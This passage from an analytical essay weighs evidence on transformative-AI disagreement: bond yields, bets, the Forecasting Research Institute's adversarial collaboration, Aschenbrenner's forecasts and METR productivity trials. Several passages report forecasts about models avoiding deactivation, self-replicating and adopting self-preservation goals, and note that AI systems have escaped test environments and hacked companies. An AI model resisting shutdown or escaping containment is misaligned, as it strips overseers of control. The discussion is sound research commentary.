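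Even a one-point rise would be hard to interpret. Long-term real rates in the United States rose by roughly that much between early 2023 and 2025. Heavy government borrowing and central banks' fight against inflation explain that rise at least as well as the possibility that investors had started to take Hubinger's 10 percent seriously.

### Bond prices on the days that matter

To separate the effect of AI from other influences, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, 2025). If investors took each release as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer, long-term yields should have jumped. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so a belief that AI would make goods cheaper can't be the only reason.

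In terms of the formula, investors seem to have lowered their expectations of growth or their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome. That would be an odd reaction to a more capable model, unless they had expected an even better one. Prices respond to the difference between what happens and what investors expected, and rumours about new models often circulate for months, so a release that impressed the public could still have disappointed investors.

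The number of releases is also small, and yields move every day for many other reasons. The falls don't prove that investors think AI is safe, but anyone who claims that investors are starting to expect transformative AI has to explain why yields fell rather than rose.

### Traders who don't hold the view, and bets nobody can collect

A common reply to the interest-rate test is that hardly anyone who trades bonds has thought about AI catastrophe. In theory, a few well-informed investors could still correct the price by profiting from everyone else's mistake. But the market for American government debt is worth tens of trillions of dollars, and the people who expect transformative AI soon control very little of that. They would also have to pay to hold their position for years before other investors noticed that they were right.

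If this reply is right, the market price is like a survey of bond traders, most of whom have never heard the argument, so their doubts are weak evidence against it. But the reply is less convincing each year, because AI companies are now among the most valuable in the world and large funds employ people to study them. It is hard to believe that by 2026 no major investor has considered explosive growth, though few may have spent long on extinction.

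The argument that nobody could collect on a bet about catastrophe applies only to extinction. Someone who expects explosive economic growth can bet on it and enjoy the winnings, though they would be worth less if everyone were rich. Someone who expects extinction can still bet on it if they are paid up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

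In effect, this is a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5 percent that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at a real rate of 2 percent, the bet is worth taking only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above about 35 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent would lose money on average on the same terms. So refusing such a bet is no sign that someone like Hubinger, whose stated probability is far below 35 percent, is insincere.

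The sceptic has a problem too, because he has to trust the believer to repay a loan that the believer has spent years expecting not to repay. The sums in such bets have been small, and a $100 bet shows little more than that both men were willing to put their views on record. Larger loans would need collateral, but a believer with collateral could spend it instead of borrowing.

Bets about capabilities avoid these difficulties, since both parties expect to be around to settle them. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, made one with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They listed ten demanding tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would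 need about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even, so by taking the bet he has told outsiders more about his confidence than most experts do.

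## Structured debate: why months of argument moved almost no one

A bet shows how confident two people are, but not why they disagree. The 2022 tournament had left superforecasters and experts far apart on AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute followed it with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design and carry out together to find the source of their disagreement. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and the team later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* (2025).

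They considered four explanations. The two groups might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or they might differ only about the longer run. Or their dispute about AI might come from broader differences in how they think the world works.

### Who took part

The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the 11 concerned participants, the institute wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10 percent. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI safety and paid for this study. It then looked more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

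The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so an outsider can't infer anything from the initial gap between the groups. The method also favoured people who were hard to persuade. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament that rewarded persuasion, and anyone persuaded by the case for alarm wouldn't have qualified as a sceptic. So the study can show that some well-informed people stay unconvinced, but not how common they are.

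The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could make this century decisive. Everyone then argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On each call, the two participants had to summarise each other's views. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

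They argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
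| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' before the debate and 167 times afterwards. Even this small change owed little to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

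The groups' disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of people within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 percent and the sceptical group's was 1 percent. But the study's definition of catastrophe does leave out a lot. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thinks it covers only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expects, because machines that took power would probably run a booming economy and keep some humans alive. The institute replied that its concerned advisers thought the definition captured enough of the risk, and that it had struggled to write a checkable question about humanity losing control of its future.

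### Whether the groups understood each other

In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the best three arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched fairly well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would take many separate failures and that killing everybody is hard. Sceptics could explain why the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem, and why competition might make companies careless. From these answers and the hours participants put in, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that poor engagement is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, though they call their evidence moderate.

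That seems right, but reciting an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding it. A commenter noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that *survival* needs many things to go right. (Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making this argument, so the sceptics may have heard it less.) Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them. In a stricter test, people who hold a view would try to tell genuine statements of it from imitations by its opponents.

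### Measuring how good a crux is

If the groups understood each other, they may still have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's belief about the larger dispute. Most were about events by 2030. For the 33 most promising, each participant spent about ten minutes estimating how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four questions.

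To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. Then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

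This reproduces the study's published figures when the logarithms are base 10. Logarithms give more weight to a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent than percentage points would, which is useful when half the participants' estimates are near zero.

A dramatic event can have no value of information, meaning that learning whether it will happen would not change a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data from the study, a sceptic with the alias Eve gives a 15 percent chance that AI will be behind many of the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve's estimate of catastrophe is 3 percent whether or not this happens.

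Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of the crux at 20 percent. If the event happens, this person's estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7. The numbers have to average out to the present estimate: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. (Anyone who expected to be more worried later, on average, should already be more worried now.) D is 0.0536 for the fall and 0.0025 for the rise, so

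VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

The best conceivable question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25 percent chance, that question has a value of 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5 percent of that maximum. Such low values were typical. The best question for the median concerned participant was worth 5.3 percent of the maximum, and the best for the median sceptic was worth 9.5 percent.

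But a question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. Value of discrimination measures how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer:

VOD = S(now) − [w × S(if C) + (1 − w) × S(if not C)]

S is the sum of the distance D between the two people's estimates, measured in each direction. The weight w is a single probability for the crux, calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. If VOD is negative, learning the answer to the crux will probably move their estimates further apart.

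### Why the best crux closed only 5 percent of the gap

The best crux for bringing the groups together was a question about dangerous capabilities. In 2023, participants considered whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation when operating in the wild. Counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together, this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while no other question was best for more than seven.

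Rosenberg and colleagues work through one middling pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael puts it at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake gives a 15 percent chance that evaluators will find the capabilities, and Yael gives 31.5, which combine to 22.2. If they do find them, Yael goes up to 30.5 percent and Blake hardly moves, so the gap *grows* to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael drops to 19.4 and the gap shrinks to about 19. The weighted average is 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale, the disagreement falls by 5.35 percent. (Rosenberg and colleagues print an expected gap of 21.48 points, apparently because they applied that percentage to the gap in points.)

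One reason the effect was so small is that nobody can expect their own forecast to change on average. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, they can't expect learning the answer to narrow the average gap between them. That gap can shrink only if they predict the crux differently and would interpret the answer in much the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal case. Alice puts extinction at 1 percent and Bob at 40, but both think it very likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only because Alice gives that growth a 1 percent chance and Bob 44, so they will almost agree once they know whether it happened. If the real dispute had a crux like this, somebody would probably have found it by now.

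The sceptics' low starting point also limits the effect. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10 percent chance that it will ever rise above 1 percent, so sceptics had to expect small changes. The long gap between 2030 and 2100 limits the effect too. The researchers may also have missed better questions, and they didn't ask whether several cruxes together might resolve more of the disagreement than any single one.

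The two groups may have pictured different events when they read the same question. A concerned participant who imagines an AI system resisting shutdown may think of one that fights off governments, while a sceptic may think of a harmless program that meets the definition on a technicality. One sceptic raised this problem with the dangerous-capabilities crux, objecting that a model might barely have the three abilities and never use them to hurt anyone. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on another forum had the opposite worry, that one detailed criterion was much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers to meet. AI systems have since escaped test environments and hacked companies, which matches part of the 2023 description but not clearly all of it.

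### What would change their minds

These are the median answers for some of the cruxes:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if yes / if no (concerned) | Risk if yes / if no (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
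| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts whom the concerned group picks agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out as one person's answers would.

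The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, but laboratory papers may not win sceptics over. Another crux was whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples of AI models adopting goals such as self-preservation as a means to other goals. The concerned group thought this 65 percent likely and the sceptics 14 percent, but it had no informational value for the median person in either group. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce.

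By contrast, the concerned group would become much less worried if theorists agreed on a solution, but this would not change the median sceptic's view. Concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding on the dangerous-capabilities crux would mean. Some thought it would mean that powerful AI was closer than they had supposed, and others that evaluators were catching problems in time.

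For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that a trusted colleague's change of mind could reflect any news at all, including discoveries that nobody in 2023 could have put into a question, while a question about growth or war covers only one kind. Some of the effect may still be herd behaviour, and their data can't rule out simple deference.

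Neither explanation does much to bring the two groups closer. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have moved at all if those researchers had halved their estimates. One of them, under the alias Gus, said that the researchers think very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so he wasn't sure why he should follow them if they changed their minds. This is consistent, since someone who gives no weight to the researchers' alarm has no reason to be reassured by them. But it also means that the answer to the question is likely to increase disagreement. Both groups expect that the researchers won't become calmer, and if they don't, the concerned participants will be more worried than before while the sceptics stay where they are.

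Forecasters may also wait for one another. If each of ten forecasters will change their forecast only when the others do, all ten can keep their old forecasts while the evidence changes. Their agreement in 2030 would then be little stronger as evidence than one opinion, like agreement among experts who all took their view from the same book.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about the long run. Sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent, and the concerned 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

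| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are separate medians too, so the columns don't add up.) Sceptics who give a 30 percent chance of disaster aren't saying that AI is safe. Several thought their own figures for this century were worryingly high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying.

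Still, the agreement may be superficial. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and two groups can arrive at similar numbers for unrelated reasons. A sceptic might think only that almost anything could go wrong in so long a time. The first row matters most for deciding what to do about AI now, and the groups were still far apart on it.

Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after AI became capable. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as driving had done, and expected robots to lag behind software. They gave a 20 percent chance that people would build powerful AI and not use it widely, compared with 4 percent among the concerned.

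Someone who accepts both of the sceptics' medians, a 90 percent chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12 percent chance of catastrophe, must be at least 99.8 percent sure that powerful AI won't cause a catastrophe this century. Past experience can't justify that confidence, because no past century had powerful AI. A sceptic could reach it by assuming, for example, that four independent safeguards would all have to fail and that each has a one in five chance of failing, which gives 0.16 percent. But safeguards may fail together, and the calculation is a theoretical argument with several steps.

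Another result suggests that rapid transformation and catastrophe are separate predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2070. The median answer was 43 percent among concerned participants and 2 percent among sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took the growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

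### What podcast guests disagree about

The podcast study *Why They Disagree* gives a rough check on these findings because it draws on interviews rather than an organised debate. It first appeared in December 2025 and now covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models each broke the guests' opinions about AI into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model merged the results. The models then compared the optimistic and pessimistic arguments and marked where the two sides clashed.

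On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Only 19 percent of the basic clashes were over present facts, compared with the 39 percent expected if clashes had followed what people talked about. Beliefs about what causes what accounted for 40 percent (29 expected), forecasts for 26 percent (11 expected), and values for 11 percent. On jobs, forecasts accounted for almost half, mostly because guests disagreed about whether new work would replace the old as it has before. Values and definitions seemed to matter more than expected only on friendship and love with machines, where the sample was too small to be sure.

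Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects many good AI systems to contain a bad one, as a spam filter contains spam. Yampolskiy replies that humanity could not recover from an existential failure, so past recoveries from smaller failures are no guide. An outsider listening to both could ignore most of their other disagreements, because four of them follow from the one about how gradually capabilities will arrive.

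The podcast study is limited because its guests are people whom one host found interesting, and the same few speakers appear in many of the comparisons. Human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and found no invented content, but deciding whether a disagreement is about facts or causes takes more judgement. Speakers also left 43 percent of their value premises unstated, so a model had to guess them. Still, the podcast study and the adversarial collaboration used very different methods, and both found people disagreeing mainly about how AI will develop and what it will do. That makes it hard for either side to dismiss the other as having the wrong values.

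### Are long arguments a bad sign?

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting, and Gus objected to risk assessments based on thought experiments instead of evidence.

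Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether this counts against the concerned group. One said it might be special pleading. If concerned participants trust long chains of reasoning about AI but not about other subjects, they may just be attached to the conclusion. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to do by giving both groups equally long arguments about, say, trade policy or ageing.

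Another reader defended the concerned group, saying their arguments have to be long because they predict something unprecedented, not because the group likes theory. On this view, a sceptic can simply point out that nobody has ever built a machine more capable than people, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen.

This reader replied that this explains the argument's length but doesn't make it any more likely to be right. He said a forecast deserves no extra credit for being difficult to argue for, and most elaborate arguments about the future have been wrong. If an argument can't persuade a group of clever people with good forecasting records, he thought, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. He noted that philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince hardly anyone except their authors.

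He is right that novelty doesn't excuse a weak step. But the objection that an argument has too many steps applies to both sides. Survival can also be described as a long chain. If humanity had a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, it would have only a 46 percent chance of avoiding it throughout. The result depends heavily on whether one multiplies the steps to disaster or the steps to safety, and the multiplication doesn't show which description is better. The podcast study also suggests that pessimists' arguments aren't much longer than optimists'. Across all the AI topics it covered, pessimists' conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimists' on 5.47.

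The sceptics' general distrust of long arguments also makes their refusal to change their minds less informative, as with the learned helplessness Scott Alexander describes. If they would reject nearly any theoretical argument of this length, they would have rejected a sound one too.

### What it means when informed people still disagree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors must agree once their probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts this result and notes that critics doubt its relevance to real disputes, mainly because it assumes identical priors. The participants in the collaboration who still disagreed after eight weeks may have started from different priors, may have known things they hadn't managed to share, or may not have weighed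 the evidence rationally.

The simplest explanation is that the two groups started with different priors. Suppose both agreed that some new evidence was ten times as likely to appear if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.12 to 1.2 percent, and the median concerned participant's from 20 to 71 percent. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to 70, even though they agreed about the evidence. So a persistent gap doesn't prove that anyone is being unreasonable. It does suggest that the participants should have spent more of their time on where their priors came from, such as whether the extinction of the mammoths is a better guide to AI than the slow spread of earlier technologies.

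Both sides may also have tacit knowledge. A safety researcher may have a feel for how models behave that they can't convey in a forum post, and a superforecaster may have a feel for how often predicted upheavals fail to happen. Neither has had feedback on catastrophes from AI, so neither intuition deserves much trust there. But some of the nearer questions do provide feedback. If the concerned group has tacit knowledge about AI, it should do better on the cruxes that resolve by 2030, several of which were technical matters that sceptics admitted lay outside their expertise.

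Motives are harder to judge. The reader who distrusted long arguments thought the concerned group had more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could move from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent without losing much. That justifies some suspicion, but a forecaster whose reputation rests on not falling for hype also has something to protect. The institute published everyone's forecasts under aliases, which should have made it easier for people on either side to give way in public, but they would still have had to admit to themselves that they had been wrong.

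Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met their deadlines more often and answered more emails than the concerned group. Early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to new experiences. The groups may therefore have differed in temperament as well as in their views on AI, though with 11 people on each side this is only a hint. If temperament does determine who finds a strange argument convincing, it could have sorted people into the two groups before any of them had examined the evidence.

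## Private experience against outside measurement

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration could read whatever the concerned participants had read, but reading doesn't provide experience of working with AI companies' unreleased systems. People at those companies often say that this experience is what outsiders lack. Outsiders can still check whether the people who have it predict well and whether their impressions match what others measure.

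### The predictions in *Situational Awareness*

The best-known version of the claim comes from a former OpenAI employee. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, could see what was coming. He said the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and gossip. An outsider could have had most of this, apart from the gossip, so he was claiming to have paid attention more than to have seen something secret.

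In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he extends two trends. The computing power used to train companies' best models had grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms had made each unit of computing about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends increased what he calls effective compute about tenfold a year. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of between 30,000 and a million between the two models.

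His best guess was another 100,000-fold increase by the end of 2027. That is faster than the trends, since growing tenfold a year for four years gives only a 10,000-fold increase. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI systems would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher, though he warned that his error bars were large. Others can estimate growth in computing power from public information, but the conclusion that this growth will let AI do a researcher's job depends on the comparison with schoolchildren, which nobody can measure.

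Some of his predictions have come due:

| Prediction in June 2024 | Due | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI masters GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions | The next model generation or two | Right |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Right for the two largest AI companies together, wrong for either alone |
| Open-source models fade | No clear date | Wrong |
| Key secrets leak to the Chinese government | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Hard to tell from public evidence |
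| AI can do an AI researcher's work | 2027 | Not due |
| The US government starts its own AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not due |

The prediction about GPQA was good. When he wrote, Claude 3 Opus answered about 60 percent of the questions correctly, and people with PhDs in the relevant field about 80 percent. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a commentator's review of the essay, reports a score of 94.3 percent by May 2026.

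The revenue prediction is harder to score. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) counts it as a miss because the highest revenue it found for any company was $60 billion, a figure that one reader thought far too high for Anthropic at the time. A few months later, You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year, including a reported $65 billion at Anthropic. The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently, which makes Anthropic's figure look larger. Admirers and critics can reach opposite verdicts from the same numbers when a forecast doesn't specify whose revenue to count or how to count it.

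The prediction about China is even harder to check. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that the breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. Neither the thief nor the victim would be keen to announce a successful theft, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that none happened.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) finds three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Its author used AI to help write it, and Claude did most of the analysis for *How did Leopold do?*, so neither is a substitute for a panel of human experts. Both find that Aschenbrenner has been right about how fast companies would invest and improve their models, but that the AI "coworker" he expected to follow has not yet arrived. This record is better than most forecasters managed in the 2022 tournament, but it supports trusting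 people who extend public trends, whether or not they have ever worked at an AI company.

### The developers who felt faster

An insider's impression of how much AI helps with their own work should be more reliable than a forecast, because it is based on direct experience. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested such impressions in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks from those projects, each taking about two hours.

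Before each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available. They didn't have to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

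S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

They also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, offering most of them up to $50 for accuracy. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the answers come to:

| Who | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, predicting | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting | 62 |
| The developers, predicting | 76 |
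| The developers, looking back afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were slower with AI, yet after months of using it they still believed it had made them faster. They predicted how long tasks would take fairly well, with predicted and actual times correlating at about 0.6, but they misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but added time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt quicker, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the developers were choosing to work more slowly because it was easier.

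The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Developers reported their own working times, though the recordings provided a check. The setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their projects very well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say that AI might save a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code. So the trial is weak evidence about what AI does for programmers in general, but much better evidence that skilled people can be confidently wrong about what it does for them.

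This result bears on any insider's claim that "you would understand if you used it every day". These developers had used AI for dozens of hours, on work they knew better than almost anyone, and they still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Why the follow-up could not settle it

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. This time AI seemed to save time, with tasks taking 18 percent less time for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. But the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

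METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most had dropped out. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR now paid $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

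Trials could understate AI's time savings if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. The saving across all ten is 27.5 percent, but if the developer holds back the last three, the trial will show only 5 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, estimates the overall saving at 6 percent, or 20 percent under assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

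The trial missed AI's keenest users, so insiders can fairly say that it didn't measure them. Surveys of AI safety researchers have a similar problem, because the people they miss are not a random group.

METR (2026) took another approach, examining how seven of its technical staff used Anthropic's Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on how much more productive the staff had become, because people give AI the jobs it does well and also use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher spends an hour having AI build an interactive chart that would have taken a week by hand, but nobody needed the chart, the researcher has not gained a week of useful work.

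METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff gave lower answers than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect.

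Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey can't show how much AI helps the average programmer. The respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. Both could be true, since the respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, but the recalled gain isn't a measurement.

### How much AI research does AI do?

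AI companies make the larger claim that AI is taking over their own research into better AI. If it is, progress could speed up sharply, and the companies' staff would know before anyone else. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

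The share of code written by AI is a weaker measure of research speed than it seems. Suppose programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast. A ten-day project then takes six days, five of other work and one of programming, so the researcher is only about 1.7 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed, unless AI also helped choose the experiments and interpret the results.

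The 26 percent figure is about leading the work, so it is closer to what matters. But Anthropic decided what counts as leading and used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the definition is sensible and the ratings are honest, outsiders can't tell whether another judge would have said 10 percent or 40. The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided Anthropic kept the same definition and its models didn't start giving higher ratings for the same work.

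METR has criticised Anthropic's earlier staff surveys for similar reasons. Two of them covered fewer than 20 people, and METR suspects that staff were reporting speed on tasks they would not have done without AI. It recommends asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with calling the system an intern, but the system is still far from doing research without people.

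Outside checks are few, and they suggest that AI is better at engineering than at research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research intended for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, which a company's code statistics would have recorded as a success, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions ended similarly. There were only two cases, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had their own answers to the same questions.

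In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) interprets performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI may be writing far more of the code without yet doing much more of the thinking. But scores can also stay flat for a few months because the test is too hard or too noisy to show progress.

OpenAI develops its programming tool Codex in public, so Epoch AI could study the work without the company's cooperation. It asked language models to estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on 8 percent of the days when someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, the work would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, since longer code isn't necessarily better.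 The result supports the claim that something has changed for these engineers, but not that AI research as a whole is several times faster.

### Judging AI by last year's failures

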